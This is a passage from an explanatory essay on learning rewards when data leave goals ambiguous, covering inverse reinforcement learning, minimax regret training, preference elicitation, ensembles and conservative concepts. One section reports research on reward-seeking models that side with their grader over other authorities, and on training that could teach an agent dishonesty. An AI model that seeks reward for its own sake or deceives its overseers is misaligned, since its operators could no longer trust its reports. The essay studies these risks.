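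In the earlier example of shaping, action $a$ leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the person's choices fit both the original reward and a shaped one that makes state 1 worth 20 more than state 2. Suppose the two states are equally valuable under the original reward. If the probability of state 1 rises to 0.6, the value of $a$ stays the same under the original reward but rises by 1.8 under the shaped one. If $\lambda = 1$ and the person used to take $a$ half the time, they would now take it about 86% of the time under the shaped reward and still half the time under the original. A few dozen new demonstrations would separate the two.

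Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that would leave the person's behavior the same in both. Two different environments can fail this test if the person's actions have little effect on what happens next. For example, a train passenger who can only choose what music to play reveals which songs they like but not which parts of the journey they enjoy, however patient they are. Observing behavior under a second discount factor is always enough in one standard class of control problems, where the next state depends linearly on the present one and the costs are quadratic. In other problems, whether it is enough depends on the environment.

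The difference also has to be large enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the learner's estimate of the log-odds of taking action $a$ is wrong by 0.01, its estimate of the gap between states 1 and 2 is wrong by $0.01 / (0.9 \times 0.1)$, or about 0.11. If the probability of state 1 had risen only to 0.501, the same error in the log-odds would have made the estimate of the gap wrong by about 11.

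A deadline can take the place of a second environment. With one step left, a person cares only about the reward for that step and any final payment. With two steps left, they also care about where the first step leads. By comparing the person's choices in the same state at both times, the learner can work out how much they value one state over another. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues, proving that these comparisons identify the reward up to a constant if the learner knows the final payment, the reward stays the same over time, and the available courses of action are varied enough. The learner needs many short demonstrations instead of one long one.

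These results apply to rewards that depend only on the state and the action. If the reward also depends on the outcome, an action's average reward changes with the odds, so the two environments no longer share a reward in the sense that the theorem requires. The learner can still narrow down the rewards using new demonstrations at different odds. In the earlier example of outcome redistribution, rewards of 1 and 0 and rewards of −9 and 10 both averaged 0.5 at even odds. A second set of odds would provide a second average, which is enough to determine both rewards when there are only two outcomes. Each set of odds provides just one average, so an action with five possible outcomes would need at least five sets.

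All of this depends on the behavioural model. Suppose a pedestrian doesn't notice that an icy path has become more slippery. They take it as often as before, and the learner concludes that they don't mind falling. The learner can sometimes detect that its model is wrong. With three or more actions in each state, two environments provide more numbers than there are unknown rewards, so a person who doesn't fit the model may behave in a way that no reward can explain. But if the learner then allows for any kind of irrationality, it faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, which adding more environments can't solve.

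### Training on cases where the goals come apart

Developers who train an agent by reinforcement sometimes already have the right reward, but the cases that distinguish the intended goal from others are too rare to affect the training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In most of the training mazes, or *levels*, the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well as "go to the cheese". A mouse that learns to go to the corner may later run skilfully past the cheese to an empty corner, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

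Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises the average reward. Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of levels, and finding it is worth 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds the exact best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at this corner-seeking policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the largest regret instead of maximising the average reward. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, the objective is

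$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big].$$

The corner-seeking mouse does badly by this measure, even if the mazes that expose it are rare. Because the mouse can see the whole maze, one policy could in principle have zero regret in every level. Any policy that comes within 0.01 of this ideal loses at most 0.01 in each level, including levels that become common only after training. This guarantee covers every level in the search space, but it weakens in proportion to how far the search falls short of finding the worst level.

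Searching for levels with high regret would work better than searching for levels with low reward. Some mazes have no route to the cheese, and a search for low reward would keep returning them even though no policy could do better there.

The simpler of the two methods they tested works as follows:

1. Draw some new levels and estimate the current policy's regret in each, without training on them.
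2. Keep the levels with the highest estimated regret in a buffer of fixed size.
3. Train the policy on levels from the buffer, update the estimates, and repeat.

The other method, ACCEL, also makes random edits to levels in the buffer and keeps the edited levels if their regret is high. Both methods require the best possible reward in a level, which is usually estimated as the highest reward the agent has earned there. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used an algorithm that solves each maze exactly.

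They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested each policy only on distinguishing levels.

| Task | Rival goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese that is usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Find cheese that is usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Collect keys and use them to open chests | Collect as many keys as possible | About 10% |

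In the corner task, every regret-based method learned the right goal when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. With exact regrets, ACCEL did well in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even one in 100,000. When none of the original levels were distinguishing, it could still succeed if its edits could create levels that were, for instance by moving the cheese.

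The usual estimate of regret failed badly in the third task. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent rarely earned a high reward in the distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimates of the highest achievable reward, and therefore of regret, were too low. As a result, the search selected too few of the levels that were most needed. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training here, apparently because its greater freedom to search made the bad estimates more harmful.

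Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. Their method therefore fixes a shortage of informative cases, but someone must already know what the agent should do in them. If the reward came from a person who was sometimes fooled, an honest agent would have high regret in the cases where that person was wrong. The search would find those cases, and training on them would teach the agent not to be honest.

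Another possible drawback of varied training is that it favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a paper from the safety lab Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers test arguments like this one.

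Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds. If they all take place in one environment, every round can reinforce both a habit that works only there and a general desire for reward. If the rounds are split evenly across 100 environments, only ten reinforce the habit, while all 1,000 still reinforce the desire for reward, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

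This argument doesn't favour seeking reward over an equally general intended goal, such as doing what the user asked. Varied examples weaken narrow rivals like "go to the corner" but leave broad ones, which differ from the intended goal only where the reward is wrong. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favour equally, and that it is "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

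The evidence so far is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from several stages of training, taught them that their grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted something else, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared earlier and later stages of training, so neither tested whether variety in training causes the effect. For now, the argument justifies testing agents in cases where the reward is wrong, but it hardly justifies avoiding varied training, because narrow training failed so reliably in the mazes.

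### Choosing a question

A learner can also ask the person, and should prefer questions whose answers would rule out the most candidates. Suppose a robot is unsure whether its owner wants the cup kept away from the laptop, and whether they want it kept low over the table. If the four possible combinations are equally likely, the robot's uncertainty is 2 bits, which means it needs answers to two perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions.

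Asking about the laptop splits the candidates two and two, so the answer is worth 1 bit. The robot could instead show a path that passes high above the table and close to the laptop, and ask whether the person objects. Three of the candidates predict "yes". A "no" would settle everything and be worth 2 bits, but it has only a 25% chance. A "yes" would leave three candidates and be worth about 0.415 bits. On average the question is worth

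$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 0.415 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits},$$

so the plain question about the laptop is better.

People also make mistakes. Let $H$ measure uncertainty in bits. The expected information from a question is then

$$H(\text{answer}) - \sum_c P(c)\, H(\text{answer} \mid c),$$

where $c$ runs over the candidates. The second term is the part of the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the right candidate. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, that part is 0.47 bits, and the question about the laptop is worth only 0.53. This correction also stops the robot from asking about two nearly identical paths. It can't predict which one the person will pick, but neither could a robot that knew the person's preferences exactly, so the answer is worth nothing.

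The most informative question isn't always the most useful. If the robot is about to move to a kitchen without a laptop, asking about the laptop and asking about the table would each give it 1 bit of information, but only the answer about the table will change what it does. It would be better to choose questions by how much regret their answers are likely to prevent.

Sadigh and colleagues applied a similar idea to robots in 2017, choosing pairs of paths for a person to compare so that the answer would reduce uncertainty about the reward. The calculation needs a list of candidates and a model of how the person answers, and misspecifying either can distort it. Selecting examples this way also doesn't always help. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports exploratory tests in which a language model learned about as well from random examples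 as from those selected for uncertainty or variety.

### Asking for a demonstration of one feature

In the laptop example, the demonstrator was too busy to keep the cup at a consistent distance, so the demonstrations lacked information about one feature. Merker and colleagues designed ASQ, a method that finds such features and requests new demonstrations of them.

ASQ assumes that people are more consistent about what they attend to. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, then compares this with simulated demonstrators who either pursued or ignored that feature. It then infers which set of features the person most likely neglected. The robot says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and the person demonstrates the task again with this in mind.

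The question helps because it changes what the person pays attention to. A strong preference can look like a weak one while the person is distracted, but once they focus fully on the laptop, their new demonstrations should show how much they care about it. ASQ therefore relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the feature in the question and on the old ones for everything else.

In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five more. A robot using ASQ generally learned faster than one that asked about random features, and it came close to one that knew which features the person had neglected. ASQ gained little when the neglected feature was height above the table, because otherwise good paths already tended to stay low. When Merker and colleagues added four irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, they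 first had a language model remove the ones most people wouldn't care about.

They also tested the idea with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations in three conditions: with no guidance, after the robot performed its current best path, and after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. The score is the change in the true reward of the paths the robot would choose afterwards, as a share of the range.

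| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Performed its current best path | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

This gain came largely from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When it gave equal weight to everything, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When it applied the special weights in all three conditions, they didn't differ to a statistically significant degree. The comparison in the table is still fair in one way, because there is no good reason to assume that the person was attending to a feature the robot hasn't named. After watching the robot's path, people often misidentified what was wrong.

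The study leaves two parts of the method untested. The robot always named the right feature, so the results don't show how well ASQ detects neglect in real demonstrations. For example, if the laptop was always out of the way, the laptop feature would hardly vary, and it could look as if the person had carefully controlled it. The participants were also told at the start that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. An indifferent person might feel obliged to avoid it once the robot had brought it up. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

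### Interviewing the person

A language model can ask about features that nobody listed in advance. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who says they enjoy reading about tennis. That person may follow the professional game or want to improve their serve, and a few articles they liked may fit either interest.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes in one of three ways: making up examples for the person to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open questions. They call this *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. Some of the 388 participants were instead in comparison groups that wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing examples. The topics were which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted each person's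 answers to new questions on the same topic.

The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three topics, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding. Those interviewed later gave answers much like those of people who had written paragraphs, so the interviews don't seem to have changed their opinions.

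The email task shows that a person's own statement of a rule can be poor evidence. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". On this topic, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information about the person. A made-up example can reveal such a conflict before the system relies on the rule.

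Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to ask questions that were informative and easy to answer, but it didn't calculate their expected information. A better model might help more here than ten years of improvements in question selection, and today's models are far more capable than the 2023 version of GPT-4. ASQ, a later and more structured method, uses statistics to choose the topic of the question and language only to ask it. One extension that Li and colleagues suggest would combine these approaches by having a language model propose questions and a calculation pick among them.

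### Using an instruction to rule out irrelevant features

People often say something while they demonstrate, and one sentence can exclude many candidates. If someone says "stay away from the laptop" and means that nothing else matters, the mention of the laptop leaves only two of the 242 preferences that Hwang and colleagues considered, and "stay away" rules out one of those. Even without "stay away", a single demonstration that goes around the laptop would probably be enough to decide between the two. In the terms used for advice about mushrooms, the sentence is more like a description than an instruction, because it identifies a feature that matters in any room.

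Their method, Masked IRL, uses a language model to turn the sentence into a *mask*. The robot receives 19 numbers about the scene, including the positions of its hand, the laptop and the person. The language model marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises the reward network if its output changes:

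$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_j (1 - m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\big|.$$

Here $m_j$ is the mark for number $j$, $\ell$ is the sentence, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with noise added to number $j$. The method adds a weighted version of this penalty to the usual measure of how well the reward explains the demonstrations. The mask thus provides an inductive bias from the person's words.

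Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but then the network could never use a number that was wrongly marked irrelevant. With the penalty, it can still learn to use that number if the demonstrations give strong enough evidence. In the experiments, deletion worked well with correct masks and badly with masks from the language model, while the penalty worked with both.

Hwang and colleagues compared Masked IRL with a method that gives the network the sentence but no mask. Masked IRL was up to 15% better at picking the better of two paths, and the other method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it. On a real robot, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the regret of the chosen paths was 59.4% lower with correct masks and 44.8% lower with the language model's masks. The difference is one measure of how much the language model's mistakes increased regret.

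Real instructions can be vague too. If someone only says "stay away", the language model uses descriptions of the person's path and the shortest path between the same two points to infer what the person was avoiding. The instruction and the demonstration are each ambiguous, but together they may have only one sensible reading. Across six simple preferences, the language model's suggestions included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time.

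| Instruction | Share of features marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant features marked relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then clarified by the language model | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |

The errors in the second column are more worrying. When the language model marks a relevant feature as irrelevant, training pushes the robot to ignore something the person cares about, whereas keeping an irrelevant feature gives the robot a little more to learn from the demonstrations. Clarifying the vague instructions made it much rarer for the model to keep irrelevant features but slightly more common for it to reject relevant ones. Hwang and colleagues also used the most accurate of five attempts when they then trained rewards on clarified instructions, so their results with vague language are probably a little optimistic.

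Even a correctly interpreted instruction can mislead the robot if the person leaves out what seems obvious. Someone who says "stay away from the laptop" presumably also wants the coffee to stay in the cup. A mask built as if the sentence listed everything that matters would train the robot to ignore the cup's angle.

### What each option costs and leaves open

| Evidence | What it takes | What the learner must assume | What may remain ambiguous |
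|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in a second environment | Enough demonstrations to estimate the person's choices in every state of both environments | The right behavioural model and dynamics, and the same reward in both places | A constant, and rewards for particular outcomes |
| Training on levels with high regret | A large supply of levels and a good estimate of regret | A correct reward in unusual levels | Goals that differ only where the reward is wrong |
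| Questions chosen for their information | One answer at a time | A list that includes the intended candidate, and a model of the person's answers | Candidates that agree on every available question |
| New demonstrations of a named feature (ASQ) | A few more demonstrations | That the person attends to the named feature | Features that never varied |
| An interview (GATE) | About five minutes of conversation | That the person's answers match their later judgements | Cases that never came up |
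| An instruction with demonstrations (Masked IRL) | A sentence with each demonstration | That the person mentioned everything relevant and the language model understood it | How much each relevant feature matters |

For a household robot, it probably makes sense to begin with an instruction, since a sentence takes the person almost no effort and can exclude most of the candidates. Questions can then clarify whatever the instruction left unclear. Demonstrations in a second environment take a lot of work, but they are useful when people can't put their preferences into words, and they can reveal that none of the rewards on the robot's list fits.

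None of the structured methods will find a candidate that is missing from the list. If the person wants the robot to avoid the laptop only when the cup is open, but the robot can only give the laptop a fixed weight, the most informative question it can ask is still about the size of that weight. An open question such as "When does the laptop matter?" lets the person say that it depends on whether the cup is open.

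## Acting while several candidates still fit

A learner often has to act before anyone has answered its questions, and it can only ask if it has noticed that its examples fit more than one candidate. Where the candidates disagree, it can weigh them against each other or choose an action that doesn't score very badly under any of them. It can also stay in situations similar to its examples, where the candidates are more likely to agree.

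### Noticing that the data leave something open

In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a learning system should detect the cases its training data don't settle and ask a person about them. The tank classifier, for example, had no training photographs of tanks in one kind of weather, so it should have asked for help when it received one. The researchers wanted a guarantee that after some period the system would make no significant mistakes, because 95% accuracy isn't enough if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

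A neural network's confidence is a poor guide to such cases. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute talk about the same proposal, gives the example of a classifier that recognised a panda with 57% confidence. After researchers changed the picture very slightly, the classifier called it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

The proposal draws on "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) introduced in *Knows What It Knows*. Cases arrive one at a time, in an order that an opponent may have chosen. The learner must either answer each case correctly or say "I don't know", after which it is told the right answer. A single wrong answer counts as failure, and the learner may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

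The simplest KWIK method keeps a list of candidates. If they all give the same answer for a case, the method returns that answer. Otherwise, it requests the correct answer and removes the candidates that were wrong. Each request removes at least one candidate, so a list of $N$ candidates leads to at most $N-1$ requests.

Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars, there are $20 \times 19 = 380$ possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 379 questions to learn to predict whether there will be a fight on any evening. An owner who memorised the outcome for each group of customers might need over a million questions.

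The method can need far fewer questions when the candidates share a helpful structure, such as costs that add up across features. Suppose a road can have a hill, a toll and traffic, and each adds an unknown amount to its cost. If a road with all three costs 3 and a road with only a hill costs 1, then a road with a toll and traffic must cost 2. The learner still can't work out the cost of a road with only traffic, so it asks. With three features, it never needs more than three questions.

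A long list of candidates makes the learner ask too much. If the list contains every possible concept, the candidates always split evenly on a new case, so the learner has to ask about every one. A restricted list, like the one Mitchell's learner used, lets it classify some new cases without asking.

Even with a restricted list of candidates, a learner that must never make a mistake can need a huge number of questions. Suppose objects have 20 yes-or-no features, and the concept requires some unknown set of them to be present. An opponent presents objects that each have exactly ten of the features, and the answer is always "no". After each answer, the concept could still require exactly the ten features of the next object, so the learner must ask about all 184,756 such objects. A learner that guessed "no" whenever it was unsure would make at most 21 mistakes, however many objects it saw. Guaranteeing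 no mistakes therefore makes sense here only if each mistake would be worse than thousands of questions.

The guarantee also requires the right candidate to be on the list. Otherwise the surviving candidates can all predict the same wrong answer, and the learner gives it without asking. If the answers eliminate every candidate, the learner can tell that the list was incomplete, but by then it may have made mistakes. Taylor and colleagues note that a version of KWIK that tolerates some errors in the list may need exponentially many labels, even when the candidates are simple weighted sums.

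If people's answers vary, the learner has to repeat its questions. The standard KWIK method needs 185 answers to estimate a single probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. And if one of the candidates is "what the labeller would say", the labeller's mistakes will count as evidence for that candidate. The essay *Reliable prediction* adds that a learner that looks for the most ambiguous cases may ask weird questions that provide little information. It suggests drawing questions from a realistic model of those that come up in practice.

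### Training predictors to disagree

Nobody can list all the rules that a large neural network might learn, so developers commonly use an *ensemble* instead. They train several networks on the same labels, starting from different random settings, and treat a case as ambiguous if the networks disagree. But networks trained in the same way share an inductive bias. If brightness is the easiest rule to learn from the tank photographs, every network may learn it and so give the same wrong answer for a tank in the sun.

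Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead trained predictors to differ. In their running example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could go by the animal or by the background. The learner also has unlabelled photographs, which include cows on sand and camels on grass. The method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called *heads*. It minimises

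$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i, f_j),$$

where $L(f_i)$ is the error of head $i$ on the labelled photographs and $I(f_i, f_j)$ is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled ones. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. An optional third term stops a head from giving every unlabelled photograph the same label.

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, a head that goes by the animal agrees with one that goes by the background half the time. Their mutual information is 0, so the method favours this pair. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work as well, because two heads could give opposite answers on every unlabelled photograph while both relied on the background. Each answer would then reveal the other completely, giving 1 bit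 of mutual information if the two answers are equally common.

DivDis then selects the photographs on which the heads differ most, a person labels them, and DivDis keeps the head with the most correct answers. In the example, one label for a cow on sand could be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the training set, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. They scored each method on whichever combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using extra labels to choose the better of those two networks raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background. DivDis scored 82.4% with two heads and 16 extra labels. With four extra labels, it did better than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128.

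*Agree to Disagree*, from the same year, also trains a diverse set of predictors to cover the possible solutions. Both approaches need data in which the rival features don't always occur together. If the Army had no photographs of tanks in the sun, even unlabelled ones, nothing in DivDis's training would separate "tank" from "dark picture".

The unlabelled data also determine which candidates the method finds. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes training images that show one handwritten digit above another, where both digits are 0 or both are 1. People notice two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also predict the label. If the unlabelled images pair a 0 with a 1, the method can separate the top digit from the bottom one. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half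 of another, it separates different features.

Later work found the same problem in systems that keep adapting after training. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that adapt to new, unlabelled images by making their predictions more confident. Five runs that differed only in their random seeds were almost equally confident by the end, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the most confident run was the second least accurate.

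Shamsi and colleagues also found that separately adapted copies tended to develop in similar ways, which limited the benefit of averaging them. So they adapted several copies together, trained them to differ, and combined their predictions. This improved accuracy by about 1% to 4%, depending on the test. The gain is much smaller than the one DivDis achieved on the birds, but this method had no labels for choosing the best copy.

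Comparing several of a language model's answers to the same request can reveal that the request is ambiguous, but not reliably. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this with programming tasks whose descriptions left out details. On average, the answers were 2.79 times as inconsistent as with the full descriptions, so varied answers are a useful warning. But on a large fraction of the incomplete tasks, all of a model's answers followed the same interpretation, so agreement is only weak evidence that a request was clear.

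Some ambiguities are not worth asking about. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks and runs AI agents on them to see whether it matters. It classes the missing information as outcome-critical if the agents consistently fail without it. Otherwise the information may be divergent or benign, depending partly on whether the runs end in different states. This is a practical way to find the ambiguities that matter, but it only works if the agents' success can be checked.

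### Choosing an action when the candidates disagree

Sometimes nobody is available to answer, or an answer would not be worth the effort of getting it. In the earlier two-outcome example, two rewards fit a person's choices equally well until the odds changed. Action $a$ is now worth 0.6 under the first reward and −1.4 under the second, while action $b$ is worth 0.4 under both.

One option is to average over the candidates. If the second reward has probability $p$, the average value of $a$ is

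$$0.6(1-p) - 1.4p = 0.6 - 2p.$$

This equals the value of $b$ when $p$ is 10%, so averaging favours $a$ below 10% and $b$ above it. Finding $p$ is difficult. The demonstrations fit both rewards equally well, so $p$ comes entirely from the learner's prior.

A worst-case rule doesn't need $p$. The lowest value of $a$ is −1.4 and the lowest value of $b$ is 0.4, so the rule picks $b$ even if the second reward has a probability of one in a million.

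However, comparing the lowest values can give arbitrary results. Adding 10 to every payoff under the second reward wouldn't change anything the person does. But $a$ would then be worth 8.6 and $b$ 10.4 under that reward, so both actions would have their lowest values under the first reward, and the learner would pick $a$. Using regret avoids this problem because regret is measured by comparing actions under the same reward. Choosing $a$ has a regret of 1.8 if the second reward is right, and choosing $b$ has a regret of 0.2 if the first one is. If the learner can choose at random, it minimises the largest average regret by taking $a$ 10% of the time, which gives an average regret of 0.18 under both rewards.

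| Rule | Choice if $p$ is 5% | Choice if $p$ is 20% | Largest possible average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | $a$ | $b$ | 1.8 for $a$, 0.2 for $b$ |
| Highest worst-case value | $b$ | $b$ | 0.2 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | $a$ 10% of the time, otherwise $b$ | $a$ 10% of the time, otherwise $b$ | 0.18 |
| Act on the first reward alone | $a$ | $a$ | 1.8 |

Averages and regret still depend on the scale of each reward. If the learner divided the second reward by 10, the tie would move from 10% to about 53%. Demonstrations don't always reveal the scale, so the learner may need a convention, such as giving every reward the same range.

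According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods work like the last row of the table. They take an arbitrary reward from those that fit, then act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli propose to choose whatever has the smallest loss in the worst case:

$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the *feasible set*, the set of all rewards that fit the data, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. When $x$ is a policy for a new environment, the loss is the regret. The loss is not averaged over $\mathcal{R}$ because the learner is assumed to know only which rewards fit the data, not how probable each one is.

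They illustrate this with a simulated person who likes some objects on a road more than others. The task is to estimate how much more value the person gets from always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fit allow any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

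The range is more informative than the estimate. It includes zero, so the feedback doesn't even establish which way of steering the person prefers. Picking one reward would have hidden this. Developers can use the worst-case loss to judge whether the data are good enough for the intended use, and Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback if that loss is too large.

They also prove that when the learner has to return a reward, the safest one may not fit the data. Similarly, if a friend might arrive at either of two stations, the safest place to wait could be halfway between them, even though the friend will not arrive there.

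A learner that needs one reward for further training can use a rule to choose among the candidates. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) learn from several imperfect demonstrators. They assume an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and the rewards consistent with all these limits form the feasible set. This set can include useless rewards, such as one that gives the same number to every action. To avoid these, they pick the reward under which the demonstrators beat a deliberately poor policy by the widest margin.

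Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 portals, where each simulated person knew how to use only one. With all 20 people, the policy that is best under the true reward fell short of optimal under the learned reward by 0.043 for the feasible-set method and 0.550 for a maximum-entropy method. The maximum-entropy method fits everyone's behaviour together, including that of the 19 people at each portal who don't know how to use it. The feasible-set method can learn from the one person who does, because a reward that made this person's route look bad would break that person's limit.

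This method depends heavily on the limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits by trial and error when they are unknown. The rule for picking a representative also doesn't protect against new dynamics. In the original version of the two-outcome example, each policy has the same average value under both rewards. Its margin over a poor policy is therefore also the same under both, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

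### Keeping to familiar cases

A learner can also avoid the cases where candidates disagree. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on a website about AI alignment, gives the example of a learner who is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule is "odd numbers", which also includes −1 and enormous numbers unlike any of the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower still. The narrowest rule accepts only the four examples. A *conservative concept* accepts as few cases as possible while still being fairly simple.

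The size principle also favours small concepts, but a conservative learner favours them because wrongly accepting something could be much worse than wrongly rejecting it. In Arbital's example, a system is shown five burritos and five other objects, and learns to make burritos. Its developers could add a poisoned burrito to the second group, but the system might still use a different poison. If the system stays close to the five good burritos, its developers don't have to think of every poison in advance.

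Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. In KWIK terms, the learner would accept only what every surviving candidate accepts. With the three simpler number rules as candidates, it would accept 7, 11 and 17 but not 9, 15 or 21. If "only these four numbers" were also a candidate, it would accept nothing new. This approach therefore shares KWIK's weakness, and developers again have to decide which candidates to leave out.

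Familiarity also protects less when a system searches hard for the best option. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that makes screwdrivers, which might choose extremely tiny ones because they are cheaper. A conservative concept should exclude those, but if it wrongly includes even one dangerous design that scores well, a thorough search may find it. Arbital therefore also suggests that a system flag any unusual step in its plans for a person to check.

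Armstrong's approach, *concept extrapolation*, aims to extend a goal to new cases. In the AXRP interview, he describes a system that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When it sees a smiling face with "sad" written on it, it should produce two candidate goals, one about faces and one about text. It can then ask which is right or look for a policy that does reasonably well on both.

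Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidate rewards, so that further gains in a reward count for less as it grows. Suppose a system can divide its effort between two goals, each rewarded by a different candidate, and effort on the first produces twice as much reward. If the system maximized the sum of the rewards, it would put all its effort into the first goal. If it maximized the sum of their logarithms, it would divide its effort equally. Rescaling a reward only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the scale of each reward doesn't affect the choice. But logarithms require positive values, so the result depends on where each reward's zero is set.

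Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested concept extrapolation on the computer game CoinRun in their paper *CoinRun*. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" were both candidates. They then placed the coin at random in new levels. Their agent explored 50 of these levels without receiving any reward and used what it saw to construct two candidate rewards.

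| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Maximises the candidate that a person chose | 71.7% |

The person provided only one bit of information, by choosing between two pictures. Even without that choice, averaging achieved about 60% of the improvement over always moving right. It probably worked well because an agent can usually meet both goals by collecting the coin and then continuing to the right. The evidence is limited to one game and a proprietary algorithm, and the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

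Combining candidates is much harder when they reward opposite outcomes. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised the case of someone who wants a high bank balance. Another candidate that fits just as well is that they want a high balance until some future date and a low one afterwards. After that date, no balance is good under both candidates. Armstrong replied that a learner should ignore such reversals unless there is evidence for them, as people do with "grue". That is sensible, but it relies on an inductive bias to remove the second candidate before the combining starts. Armstrong accepted that combining doesn't work for strictly opposed values and described his version as a placeholder.

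### What caution gives up

The obvious objection to caution is that people want learning systems to handle new cases. MIRI's talk accepts that a conservative system might reject perfectly good sandwiches in order to avoid toxic ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on the stakes. If an unfamiliar option would bring a gain $g$ when it is acceptable and a loss $l$ when it isn't, taking it is better on average when the probability $p$ that it is unacceptable satisfies

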